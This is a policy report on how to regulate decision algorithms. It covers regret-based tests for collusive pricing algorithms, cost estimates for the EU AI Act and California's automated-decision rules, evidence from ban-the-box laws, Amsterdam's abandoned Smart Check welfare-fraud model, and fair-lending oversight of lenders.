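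Comparing the seller with one fixed price is not enough. A seller may have useful information, such as a forecast of busy days, and the test has to allow for it. Suppose the shop charges $10 on 50 busy days and $8 on 50 quiet days, and the regulator has estimated what it would have earned at each price:

| Days | Profit at $10 | Profit at $9 | Profit at $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 days on which it charged $10 | $120 | $150 | $120 |
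| 50 days on which it charged $8 | $20 | $60 | $120 |
| Average of all 100 days | $70 | $105 | $120 |

No single price would have earned more than the shop's $120 a day, so its regret by the first definition is zero. But it should have charged $9 on busy days. Calibrated regret takes each price the seller charged and measures how much more the best price would have earned on those same days. Here it is $30 on half the days, or $15 a day overall. Hartline, Wang and Zhang show that a rival can manipulate an algorithm into charging high prices if it has low regret only by the first definition.

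### What the test needs

The regulator has to know what the shop would have sold at prices it rarely charged, so the original test required the algorithm to try every price sometimes. Ten days at $9 may not be enough to estimate sales at that price. If daily sales have a standard deviation of 15 units, the ten-day average is typically off by about 5 units, which moves the estimated profit by about $14, half of the regret in the first example.

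The 2025 version drops this requirement by assuming the worst that the data allow. If the shop had never charged $9, and the regulator assumed only that sales do not rise with price, average sales at $9 could be anywhere from 30 to 60. The regulator would assume 60, which gives a profit of $180 a day. A seller that never experiments therefore risks failing, even if it competes.

The test also depends on the seller's costs. If the product in the first example costs $8 rather than $6, the daily profits at $10, $9 and $8 are $60, $50 and $0, so $10 is the best price. The result changes at a cost of $7.50. If the regulator can't verify the cost, one option is to fail the shop only if no plausible cost would justify its price. This shop would fail if the plausible range were $5 to $7 but pass if it were $5 to $8, so sellers would have a reason to exaggerate their costs.

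The regulator also needs periods short enough that rivals cannot react within them. If a rival can match a price cut within minutes, a shop that tries $9 for a day will win few extra customers, and the data will show little regret even though both shops charge high prices.

### High prices without threats

A rule on design could ban algorithms that punish price cuts, but *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can rise above the competitive level without such punishment. In its model, one seller uses any no-regret algorithm, a learning program that over time earns, on average, at least about as much as the best fixed price would have. The second seller then chooses a pricing policy, which only has to earn at least as much as random pricing would for prices to end up above the competitive level.

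This happens even if the second seller draws its prices from a fixed distribution and never responds to the first, so it cannot threaten anyone. If the second seller often charges high prices, the learning program learns to charge high prices too, because doing so is profitable. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that two such strategies can each be the best response to the other and lead to near-monopoly prices.

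An inspector who read both programs would find no punishment in either. The regret test does better, because the seller that keeps its prices high would normally have earned more by undercutting the other, so it would fail. But the learning program could still pass even though its customers also pay too much.

### Comparison with credit and hiring

Results are in some ways easier to monitor for prices than for decisions about applicants. A regulator can often collect prices without a firm's help and does not need to know anyone's race or sex. A regret test also does not require guesses like those about how rejected applicants would have turned out, because the seller can try another price and record the sales.

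A regulator can calculate a gap in approval rates from the results alone, but to tell whether a price is too high it needs a benchmark, which requires estimating demand and cost. If two landlords raise rents by 5% in the same month, they may be colluding, or a large employer may have moved to town. Actual rents are also hard to observe, because landlords advertise one rent and may sign leases at a discount. And there can be too few observations. A building that leases five apartments a month produces 60 a year, which the regulator would have to divide among all the rents the landlord tried.

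Inputs are easier to monitor when many sellers share one vendor. New York City could not find out which employers its hiring law covered, but one monitor with access to RealPage's code can check the data behind recommendations to landlords across the country. The monitor can also find the age and origin of a record in the vendor's files, whereas deciding whether a variable is a proxy for race takes statistical work. An input rule therefore suits shared software better than lending models, provided the harm comes from the shared data and not from the shared formula.

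Testing a model before use works less well for pricing algorithms than for credit models. A credit model gives the same applicant the same score whatever other lenders do, so a regulator can test it on a standard set of applicants. A pricing algorithm's behavior depends on its rivals, and margins at the German stations rose only when both competitors had the software. A regulator would have to test the algorithm in a simulated market against programs that other sellers might use, and an algorithm that passed could still produce high prices against a program the regulator had not included.

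## What each kind of rule costs firms

Complying with a rule on its algorithms can cost a firm in five ways. The firm buys audits and writes documents. It employs people to test the model and answer the regulator. It may have to use a less accurate or less profitable model, and it may have to delay the model's launch. It also risks misreading the law. Some of these costs are roughly fixed for each system, while others grow with the number of decisions.

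| Cost | Rules that add most to it | What it grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and audit fees | Design-process rules and model tests | The number of systems and major updates |
| Staff | Design-process rules, output rules, and input rules that cover proxies | Mostly the number of systems |
| Lost accuracy or profit | Input rules, and output rules that limit a gap | The number and size of the decisions |
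| Delay | Model tests and assessments before launch | What the new model would have earned each day |
| Legal uncertainty | Output rules with no threshold, and vaguely worded design duties | The number of jurisdictions and the size of the penalty |

A plain ban on using marital status adds almost nothing to the first two rows, because the lender only has to delete a column, but the lender loses whatever accuracy that column provided. The cost of delay depends on the size of the business. If an assessment holds up a launch for 60 days, a lender whose new model would earn €10,000 more a day loses €600,000, and one whose model would earn €100 more a day loses €6,000.

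### Estimates for the EU's AI Act

The official estimates mostly cover documents, audits and staff. Before proposing the AI Act in 2021, the European Commission ordered a cost study from the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies. CEPS gives the main figures in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). A firm that previously met none of the Act's requirements would spend an extra 17% of its investment in a high-risk system to comply. The study assumed that 10% of AI systems would count as high-risk, and the Commission expected between 5% and 15%. A provider with no quality-management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

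*AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, by Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, used the same study to reach a far larger total. It also put the cost for a typical small or mid-sized firm with one high-risk system at up to €400,000. CEPS replied that Mueller had probably applied the 17% to all AI investment, as though every system were high-risk and no firm already did any of the required work. If 10% of that investment is high-risk, the total would be about €3.1 billion over five years. The Commission's range for that share, 5% to 15%, gives €1.6 billion to €4.7 billion. Firms that already do some of the work would pay less.

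CEPS thinks the €400,000 is the most a firm would pay to set up a new quality system and maintain it for a year, and that only a firm without such a system would pay it. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Mueller defended including this cost, while Commission staff called that "misleading" because most companies that make AI already have a quality system. Each side may be right about different firms, since a large bank probably has most of such a system already, but a ten-person start-up that sells résumé-screening software may not.

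Intellera (2022), in a study of small firms, makes the more useful criticism that the official study calculated compliance costs as a fixed share of the AI market's value, which hides the difference between large and small firms. At 17%, a firm that spends €100,000 on a high-risk system would pay €17,000 to comply, and a firm that spends €10 million would pay €1.7 million. But if both need a new quality system, each would pay at least €193,000 for it. That is nearly twice what the first firm spends on its high-risk system and about 2% of what the second firm spends.

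CEPS accepts that the real costs could be higher or lower than its estimates, which predate the final text of the Act. The costs depend heavily on the technical standards that will set out how firms can show they comply. According to *Making digital regulation work*, which describes interviews with 23 AI providers in the EU, badly made standards could lock firms into "costly, perennial compliance efforts". A German AI industry association was one of the two bodies behind the interviews, so the providers' complaints are to be expected. Even so, a firm cannot budget for compliance documents until it knows what they must contain.

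The Digital Omnibus has postponed this expense for lenders, employers and insurers until December 2027, and a bank that launches its model before then may avoid it for years.

### California's estimate

California has broken its estimate into parts, which makes it more informative. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) drafted rules that require certain businesses to assess the risks of how they use personal data, to let consumers opt out of some automated decisions, and to carry out yearly cybersecurity audits. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), economists at a Berkeley consultancy and California State University, Sacramento, prepared the required economic assessment. The form that the CPPA (2024) filed with the state gives these direct costs to businesses:

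| Part of the rules | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions | $835 million | $125–250 million |
| Risk assessments | $207 million | $31–62 million |
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0 billion | $308–615 million |
| Changes to existing privacy rules | $369 million | None listed |

Automated decisions and risk assessments account for only about 30% of the rule's $3.5 billion first-year cost, so the total overstates the cost of regulating algorithms. In each of the three rows that list later costs, those costs are 15% to 30% of the first-year cost. The economists seem to have applied the same assumed ratio to all three, so the later figures are weaker evidence than the first-year ones.

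The benefits have even less to do with algorithms. The California Department of Finance (2024) put them at $1.5 billion in the first year and an average of $18.6 billion a year over ten years, and attributed the first-year figure mainly to fewer cybercrimes. Subtracting the cost of the automated-decision rules from these figures therefore wouldn't show whether those rules are worthwhile.

Business groups that opposed the rules criticized the estimate. The California Chamber of Commerce called the agency's analysis "paper-thin" and said that even by that analysis, tens of thousands of Californians would be out of work before the end of the decade. In a comment that the CPPA published, the state's association of real-estate agents projected that audits and risk assessments could cost more than tens of thousands of dollars per firm, and said that consumers would pay.

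The agency then narrowed the rules in May 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations*, 2025) and adopted them that July. The final version phases in cybersecurity audits by revenue and applies the automated-decision duties only to "significant decisions". Citizen Portal's *CPPA adopts automated‑decision and cybersecurity audit rules after contentious public comment*, a local-government news report, says that staff credited these and other revisions with cutting the ten-year cost from more than $10 billion to about $4.8 billion. Changing the definition of a covered system changed the total by billions of dollars, much as changing the share of high-risk systems did in the European dispute. An agency can reduce a rule's cost by covering fewer decisions, but people affected by the excluded decisions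 lose the protection.

### Two lenders of different sizes

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected in its *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations* that California's rules would especially burden small businesses. That is a fair complaint about any large fixed cost. An output rule can distribute the burden differently, as an example with two lenders shows. The cost of the quality system comes from CEPS, and the other numbers are invented.

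Suppose a design-process rule requires each lender to set up and maintain a quality system. At CEPS's lowest estimate, setup costs €193,000, or €38,600 a year over five years, and maintenance brings the yearly cost to €110,000. Suppose an output rule instead requires a yearly test of approval rates, which costs €20,000, and a lender that fails pays €100 for every application it decided that year. If each lender has a 5% chance of failing, the expected penalty is €5 per application.

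| Yearly cost | Small lender (2,000 applications) | Large lender (200,000 applications) |
|---|---|---|
| Design-process rule | €110,000 | €110,000 |
| Per application | €55 | €0.55 |
| Output rule: testing | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Output rule: expected penalty | €10,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Output rule: total | €30,000 | €1,020,000 |
| Per application | €15 | €5.10 |

The small lender pays less under the output rule, while the large lender pays less under the design-process rule. The two rules cost the same at 18,000 applications a year.

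The result depends on how the law sets the penalty. With a flat penalty of €500,000, close to the yearly maximum for one violation of New York City's hiring law, the expected penalty would be €25,000 for either lender. The output rule would cost each lender €45,000, or €22.50 per application for the small lender and about €0.23 for the large one. The expected cost also understates the risk to the small lender, since a single €500,000 penalty could put it out of business.

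The small lender may also be more likely to fail by chance. Suppose 20 of its 2,000 applicants belong to a minority group, and it approves half of all applicants without regard to group. The minority group's impact ratio would fall below 0.8 in about one year in five. If that alone triggered the penalty, the lender's expected yearly cost would rise from €30,000 to €60,000, still less than the quality system would cost. The regulator could penalize only statistically significant gaps, but then it would rarely catch a small lender that does discriminate.

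Small firms can avoid much of the fixed cost by buying a model. CEPS points out that only providers of high-risk systems need a quality-management system, so a vendor with 100 client lenders could spread the €110,000 and charge each €1,100. But all 100 lenders would then repeat the model's mistakes.

### Accuracy and profit

A lender that removes a variable loses whatever that variable contributed to its predictions. If the variable is race, the lender also can no longer correct other inputs that understate one group's ability, such as the college records discussed earlier or the biased recommendation letters that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. It then turns away some customers who would repay.

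The credit-card study by Blattner and colleagues is one of the few to compare directly how much each kind of rule reduces accuracy. Limiting the inputs to five variables raised the squared prediction error by 18% relative to the unrestricted model when the lender chose the variables, and by 22% when the regulator did. Constraining the model's behavior, by keeping all 518 variables but restricting how the score treated a few of them, raised the error by about 10%. A rise in squared error does not convert directly into lost profit, however.

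A less discriminatory algorithm should cost less than either restriction, because the firm chooses among models that perform about equally well. The total loss can still be large. In the earlier hypothetical, the fairer model raised the default rate from 3.0% to 3.1%. A lender that makes 100,000 loans of $10,000 each would have 100 more defaults and, if it recovers half of each defaulted loan, would lose $500,000. A lender that makes 1,000 such loans would have one more default and lose $5,000. If finding the fairer model costs $50,000 in staff time, the extra defaults are the main expense for the large lender, while the search is the main expense for the small one.

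Some changes cost nothing or pay for themselves. National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), a lawsuit against the CFPB's new Regulation B, mentions lenders that changed how they treat non-taxable income because of concerns about disparate impact. Such a change could help the lender. A retiree with $2,000 a month in untaxed benefits can afford the same loan payment as a worker who earns $2,500 and pays 20% in tax. A lender that compares their pre-tax incomes underrates the retiree and loses a good customer.

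Advocates of search duties rely on cases like this one, and opponents rely on cases in which the more profitable model has the wider gap. The total cost depends more on how often each kind of case occurs than on the cost of a single search, but the official estimates for Europe and California do not measure that frequency.

### The savings claimed for Regulation B

*Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, summarizes the cost-benefit analysis that the CFPB had to do when it dropped disparate impact from its credit rules. The CFPB expected lenders to save on monitoring, training and lawsuits after modest one-time costs to update their policies. It thought some consumers might get lower prices or faster decisions, but expected others to face weaker legal protection or more difficulty in getting credit. It gave no total for the savings, saying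 it lacked the data.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and its fellow plaintiffs argue that the CFPB contradicts itself. The agency says consumers will lose little because the Fair Housing Act and other laws still forbid unjustified disparities, yet it also says lenders will gain a great deal of freedom. If the other laws still bind lenders, the savings must be small, and if those laws don't bind them, the harm to consumers must be larger. The argument is strong for mortgage lenders but weaker for a company that only makes car loans in a state with no disparate-impact rule, since nothing else requires that company to keep testing its results.

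The lawsuit contains some evidence that lenders spent money on compliance. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fair-lending analysis and software, and they say they have lost work because lenders have reduced or stopped their purchases. Those lost sales are savings for the lenders. Both firms have a business interest in the old rule, and the complaint gives no figure for their losses.

Lawyers have advised lenders not to count on large savings. Husch Blackwell told clients to update their compliance programs rather than dismantle them, and to keep their proxy analysis and monitoring in place, because state laws, private lawsuits and the Fair Housing Act still apply. It also told them to prepare in case a court overturns the rule. A lender that follows this advice pays for both the old system and the new one. The plaintiffs add that lenders may need one set of compliance rules for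 mortgages and another for other loans. In American Banker's *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*, Elena Babinecz, who once managed the agency's rulemakings on credit discrimination, predicted that the agency "will struggle to justify its cost-benefit analysis".

### Flexibility or a clear threshold

Coglianese and Lazer argue that performance standards let each firm find its own cheapest way to comply. Their argument depends on the firm knowing the target, but disparate-impact law does not set one.

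New Jersey's rule shows how an open standard can add to a firm's costs. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD With Broad Reach* (2025), a housing lender whose policy has a disparate impact must prove with empirical evidence that no less discriminatory alternative exists. In practice, the lender must search for one and record the search, so this output rule requires much of the same paperwork as a design-process rule. The state also deleted a phrase requiring the alternative to be "equally effective". A lender may therefore have to adopt a model that costs it more, and the phrase "need not be identical" does not specify how much more. The article adds that a firm may be liable even if someone else built the tool and the firm took reasonable steps that failed.

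Under a fixed limit of 0.8, a lender with an impact ratio of 0.82 could stop searching and price its remaining risk. That certainty is especially useful to a small firm that cannot afford a legal opinion on every model. But in the United States, a firm that adjusts its scores by race to reach 0.8 risks a disparate-treatment claim. The complaint against the CFPB cites letters from the Consumer Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce as evidence that lenders may end their voluntary searches for disparities because they fear the agency would treat any correction as disparate treatment.

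Some companies want to keep the open standard. The complaint also quotes a group that includes Upstart, Block and Chime as telling the CFPB that disparate-impact liability was part of a "pro-innovation framework". Online lenders have reason to think so because the standard lets them justify an unfamiliar model by its results.

A regulator could give firms certainty without a quota by setting a minimum number of alternative models to test instead of a maximum gap. For example, a lender could comply by testing that number of models and adopting the one with the smallest gap among those within 1% of the best model's performance. Some lenders already search this way. The lender would know its largest possible loss of accuracy in advance, but it would still have to pay for the search. None of the official estimates compares the cost of an output rule with that of an input or design-process rule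 for the same firms, so the claim that flexible rules are cheaper rests on theory.

### What the regulator pays

Rules that make firms assess themselves cost the government little. The California Department of Finance estimated that the state would spend $44,625 once and $66,035 a year on new staff and extra work at the CPPA and the state's Department of Justice. Firms would spend about $1 billion a year on average, so the state would spend about seven cents a year for every $1,000 firms spend. The state's budget would barely pay for one person, who could not read many of the risk assessments.

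Output rules move some of the work to the regulator, which has to collect results, estimate applicants' race where nobody recorded it, and defend its statistics in court. Model tests move even more work to the regulator. Suppose 2,000 lenders have three models each, and an examiner who costs $150,000 a year can test ten models a year. Testing every model once a year would take 600 examiners and $90 million. Testing only the 5% of models with the worst results would take 30 examiners and $4.5 million, plus the cost of gathering results from all 2,000 lenders.

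## Whether the rules change the decisions firms make

A rule justifies its cost only if it changes who gets the job, the loan or the benefit. Researchers have seldom measured this directly. The best evidence on input rules comes from US laws that hide facts about job applicants from employers, but it concerns people reading applications, not algorithms. For design-process rules, the most informative case is a welfare-fraud model that the city of Amsterdam built and then abandoned. For output rules, the main evidence comes from interviews with people who check lenders' models for discrimination.

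### Laws that hide criminal records

"Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about convictions on a job application. Employers can still check later, in New Jersey after the first interview and in New York City after a conditional job offer. Supporters expected the laws to help Black men in particular, because they are more likely to have a criminal record.

Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested the effect of laws that made employers remove questions about criminal convictions from job applications. They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the laws took effect there. According to an earlier version of the study, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), the applications went out in pairs, one with a distinctively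 Black name and one with a distinctively white name. The researchers randomly chose which applicants had a felony conviction. Many employers had never asked about convictions, so the laws did not affect them. Agan and Starr compared these employers with those that had to remove the question, which let them separate the effect of the laws from other changes in the job market.

Employers that asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call back an applicant without one, so the question clearly hurt people with convictions. But laws banning the question widened the racial gap in callbacks. At employers that had asked it, White applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws and 43% more afterward. Agan and Starr think these employers guessed at records from race and exaggerated the real difference in conviction rates.

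Suppose an employer calls back 12% of applicants without a conviction and 8% of those with one. If a rule then stops it from asking about convictions, it assumes that white applicants have none and that each Black applicant has a 50% chance of having one. The callback rate for white applicants with convictions rises from 8% to 12%. The rate for Black applicants with convictions rises from 8% to 10%, but the rate for Black applicants without convictions falls from 12% to 10%. Agan and Starr's results followed this pattern, with white applicants who had records gaining the most.

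Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, studied employment because a callback does not always lead to a job. They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey, from 2004 to 2014. Their main sample was 503,419 responses from men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree. They compared changes in employment in places that adopted a ban-the-box law with changes in places that did not. The laws reduced the probability that a Black man in this group had a job by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%. Doleac and Hansen also found a drop of 2.3 points for Hispanic men, but it was only marginally significant and had disappeared by the third year.

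Later work casts doubt on the employment result. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in the record of which places had which laws. The effect remained in the Current Population Survey but disappeared in the American Community Survey, which is much larger and should detect an effect of that size more easily. Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the period to 2019, by which time many more laws covered private employers. They estimated that employment of young Black men without a degree fell by three to four percentage points under the laws between 2004 and 2014 and rose by two points between 2014 and 2019, with no significant effect over the whole period. The early drop came mainly from laws that applied only to state jobs, and Kaestner and Wang doubt that such narrow laws could have had such a large effect.

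Many employers may not have changed their practices after bans on asking about criminal records in job applications. One study found that 21% of businesses in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area still asked in 2016, despite the ban there. This undercuts the idea that input rules are easy to enforce, since the ban covered only one question on a public form. Employers can also run a background check early without telling anyone.

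The callback experiment is still good evidence that hiding a fact can change whom employers choose, because the researchers controlled everything the employers saw. Researchers have not settled whether the change reduced Black men's employment overall.

Some laws ban employers from checking applicants' credit histories, partly to narrow racial gaps. Doleac and Hansen report a 2016 study by Bartik and Nelson, which found that these bans reduced the rate at which Black job-seekers found work by 7% to 16%. They also cite research by Wozniak, which found that Black employment rose by 7% to 30% when employers required drug tests. The explanation is that the credit bans left applicants with clean records unable to prove it, while drug tests gave them a way to do so.

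### When a formula makes the decision

These results do not transfer directly to algorithms. A recruiter who cannot see whether an applicant has a conviction can still see a name, and may exaggerate how likely someone with that name is to have one. A model trained on accurate records would not exaggerate this likelihood, and lenders and employers may not lawfully give it the applicant's race. But when a fact is hidden from the model, it would still spread the associated risk over everyone who resembles the people with that fact, as the simulated mortgage lender did when it predicted higher risk for minority applicants without data on race. The hiring studies are a reason to be cautious about input bans for models, but they don't show how large the effect would be.

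One European Union ban does apply to formulas. A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice has barred insurers since December 2012 from charging men and women different prices for the same cover. Suppose young male drivers cost an insurer €1,200 a year on average and young female drivers €800. If the groups are the same size, a single price would be €1,000. But suppose the insurer also knows each driver's occupation, and that 90% of the young builders it insures are men and 90% of the young nurses are women. If sex is the only reason their costs differ, builders cost €1,160 on average and nurses €840. An insurer that prices by occupation would therefore charge builders €320 more than nurses, compared with the €400 difference between men and women before the ban. A female builder would pay €1,160, up from €800.

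Whether a real ban works this way depends on which variables insurers keep and whether regulators treat them as proxies. Average prices for men and women are a poor measure of a ban's success, because they could move closer together while some women pay far more than before.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more of the applications with errors.

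After other Dutch algorithms caused scandals, the city took most of the steps a design-process rule would require. Its developers chose a model whose predictions people can trace to individual variables. They limited it to 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postal codes. The city commissioned a review from the consulting firm Deloitte, consulted data protection officials and assessed the effect on human rights. It also presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and advocates. The council's objections led the city to use fewer variables and drop age, but the council still asked it to stop. The council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate.

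The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and then tested it on recent applications. City investigators checked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by a nonprofit newsroom that obtained the model and the city's results, gives the figures for people with and without Dutch citizenship:

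| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants the model wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing wrong whom the model flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants with nothing wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city had chosen the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off by that measure, but Dutch applicants were worse off by the third, because flags on them were more often mistaken. The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as people of Western nationality.

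The city also tested its caseworkers, which organizations rarely do before replacing them. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had warranted investigation and more weight to those whose applications had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. After retraining, the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

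Reweighting had side effects that the city's chosen measure did not capture. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap on the third measure grew substantially. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and their disadvantage grew. The city had not checked how the model treated parents. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), which simulated the technique, found that it does the most harm to small groups in which the predicted outcome is more common, and that neither overall accuracy nor measures of equal treatment reveal this harm. It recommends comparing each group's error rates before and after reweighting.

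### The pilot and the decision to stop

In mid-2023 the city ran the Smart Check model on nearly 1,600 real applications. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, predicted that it would treat almost all groups more equally than the existing process and identify suspicious applications better than staff.

Neither prediction held. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was about as likely to be right. Its bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch applicants.

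Lighthouse Reports traces the excess of flags to the training data. More than half of the past cases in that data had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The cutoff score was therefore too low for real applicants, and raising it would have fixed the problem. The reversal is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. Even if the model treated both alike, a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in six. The city could not compare the model with the caseworkers on the same applications, because the model had replaced their screening during the pilot.

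The project manager wanted about 12 more months of testing, but an outside adviser recommended stopping. According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, he argued that the model carried an inevitable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify it. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

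The design process removed variables from the model and caught the first bias before it harmed anyone. But the model then passed every check and failed in use, and the city found out only because it kept measuring results. That is a problem for testing before launch as well as for design-process rules. Groot Wassink decided to stop in large part because he had to answer to a city council that would have criticized him for continuing. A lender with a profitable model and the same test results would have less reason to give it up, and the rules that Amsterdam followed would not have required the lender to do so.

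### Lenders under supervision

US lenders have worked under an output rule for much longer. Until this year's change to Regulation B, federal regulators expected them to look for unjustified gaps in their results, and examiners checked whether they did. Black and colleagues use their 35 interviews to give the first account of how this oversight affected the firms internally.

Every interviewee at a lender subject to the law described a unit responsible for fair lending, and nearly all described a formal testing procedure. The firms first rate each model by how directly it affects customers. Models that approve loans or set prices get the most thorough review, which includes comparing results by race and sex. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". An outside specialist who also knew the insurance industry saw no regular testing there and thought insurers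 would begin only if a law required it.

Firms that find a gap don't necessarily close it. Most still look for a fairer model by removing one variable at a time, and several interviewees said this no longer works on complex models. One engineer's firm had switched to a machine-learning method that reduced bias far more.

Many firms keep using the old method because they fear disparate treatment claims. They separate the people who build a model from those who test it, so that the builders never see data on race. At some firms the builders cannot see the test results either. The testers tell them to change the model, but not what is wrong with it. One bank gives its builders a tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race, but limits how often they can use it because the bank worries that someone who ran it 150 times could work out the racial data. The ban on using race in decisions,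 which is an input rule, makes it harder for lenders to meet the output rule.

Fair lending staff advise, but business managers make the final decision. An executive may decide that a fairer model is not worth its cost and accept the legal risk. Some firms refuse to give up any performance for a fairer model. One specialist pointed out that the same firms let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or even 5% over time before they retrain it, and asked why a similar loss was unacceptable when it would narrow a racial gap.

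Firms also tend to do only what examiners look for. One engineer said tests covered race and sex but not the law's other protected characteristics, because regulators had not objected. A lawyer's firm often skipped statistical tests for models built on ordinary credit data, partly because nobody was sure what the tests would change. Where a disparity remains, the firm writes a memo for the regulator explaining its business reasons. Black and colleagues conclude that this work can become a way to defend existing models rather than find better ones.

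The people interviewed had reasons to present their work favorably, or to complain about colleagues who overruled them. The researchers contacted more than 100 practitioners, partly through their own networks, and 35 took part. None worked at a small lender or for a state regulator. More importantly, the interviews covered what firms do but couldn't show whether lenders approved more of their creditworthy applicants. Finding that out would require loan records from before and after a firm adopted a fairer model, or from similar lenders, some examined and some not.

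### Why examinations mattered more than lawsuits

Interviewees attributed most of this work to examinations. Bank regulators can examine lenders on a regular schedule, even if nobody has complained. The EEOC relies almost entirely on complaints from workers. New York City also relied on complaints to enforce its hiring law, and received only two in two years.

Supervision also strengthened the staff who wanted change. One lawyer described citing each new settlement with another lender to argue that the company should raise its own standard. Guidance had a similar effect. After the CFPB published a paper on estimating race from names and addresses, many lenders adopted the method because it gave them a test the regulator accepted.

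The same discretion makes the system fragile. The CFPB needed only a memo to end bias examinations based solely on statistical evidence, before it rewrote Regulation B. Examinations are also confidential, so the public could not see what lenders had been doing or when they stopped. Vendors of fair-lending software say that lenders have since bought less of it, which would fit the interviewees' view that firms test because examiners expect it.

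### Going back to human judgment

A firm can avoid a rule that applies only to algorithms by returning to human decisions or by putting a person between the algorithm and the result.

Amsterdam took the first course, though no law required it, and returned to screening by caseworkers, which its own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on that bias but has repeatedly postponed it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objected that returning to the old process was also a decision, and that this process had its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human decision-makers.

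Adding a person to the decision can cost less than giving up the algorithm. New York City's hiring law does not apply if the employer gives the software's score less weight than an interview. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender that has an employee confirm each refusal can argue that the right does not apply. Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check stated that the system involved no automated decision-making, because staff reviewed each flag and made the final decision. Applicants whom the model flagged still faced scrutiny they might otherwise have avoided.

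In an article on human oversight, Gillis observes that the EU's AI Act and Canada's directive on automated decisions both require human control but focus their testing on the algorithm alone. With Jann Spiess and Bryce McLaughlin, she uses a formal model to show why testing only the algorithm can fail. Leaving a protected characteristic out of an algorithm may widen the gap between groups in the final decisions if the person who uses the score is biased.

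Suppose a hiring model that ignores sex gives a man and a woman with identical files a score of 70. The manager wrongly believes that women do worse on the job than their files suggest, and lowers the woman's score to 60. If the model had used sex and still given her a 70, that score would already reflect how women with files like hers had performed, and a manager who knew this would have less reason to lower it. A test of the sex-blind model alone would show that it treats the man and the woman equally, but would not detect the manager's change.

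An output rule can avoid this problem by covering the final decision, whoever makes it, so that a firm would gain nothing by moving a biased decision from software to staff. Human decisions can be measured if an organization records them, as Amsterdam showed by applying the same measure to its caseworkers and its model. Input rules have no equivalent remedy, because Amsterdam could not stop caseworkers from noticing applicants' names even though it could keep nationality out of the model.

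## Harms to individuals that each kind of rule misses

An output rule that covers only the final decision can miss people whom an earlier step excluded. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state had provisionally promoted Winnie Teal and three other Black employees to supervise welfare eligibility, and they had done the job for almost two years. To keep it, they had to pass a written test. All four failed, and the state dropped them from consideration.

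Connecticut had set the pass mark at 65, apparently to narrow the racial gap, but white candidates still passed far more often. More than a year after the four employees sued, and about a month before the trial, the state chose whom to promote from the people who had passed.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
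| Promoted, as a share of those who passed | 11 (42.3%) | 35 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
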